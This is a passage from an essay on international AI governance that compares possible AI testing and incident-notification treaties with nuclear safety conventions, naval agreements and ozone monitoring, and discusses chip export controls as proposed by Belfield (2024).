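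Negotiators could specify what the required states must have instead of naming them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which members review one another's safety reports, is the closest nuclear equivalent of an AI testing agreement. To enter into force, it needed 22 ratifications, 17 of them from states with a nuclear installation, according to the IAEA. This kind of rule stays current because any state that builds a reactor starts to count. But it works best when many states qualify and none is indispensable. If an AI testing agreement required ratification by one state with a frontier developer, the United States could meet that requirement without China.

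### Companies, hidden incidents and copies

The American and Soviet navies could order their captains to behave differently. Governments have less control over AI developers, because companies own the models and usually learn of an accident first. States can still promise to report accidents at private companies, as they do under the nuclear notification convention. But nuclear operators work under licences and regular inspection, whereas the American government has rejected mandatory licensing for frontier AI.

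AI incidents are also much harder to detect from outside. In 2018 scientists found from air measurements that emissions of a banned ozone-damaging gas were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. An AI attack may leave no trace of its origin, and outsiders may not notice it at all. A government could therefore hide an AI accident with less risk of exposure than a radiation leak, so an AI notification agreement would rely more on its members' honesty.

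Treaty rules on outsiders are weaker for AI models because models can be copied. A battleship sold in breach of the Washington treaty would have added one ship to one foreign navy, while a single set of published weights can supply every country. Trade measures would work better on chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only states with certified AI rules should be able to import advanced chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear good that Belfield considers. But Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms meant that frontier training no longer needed enormous amounts of compute.
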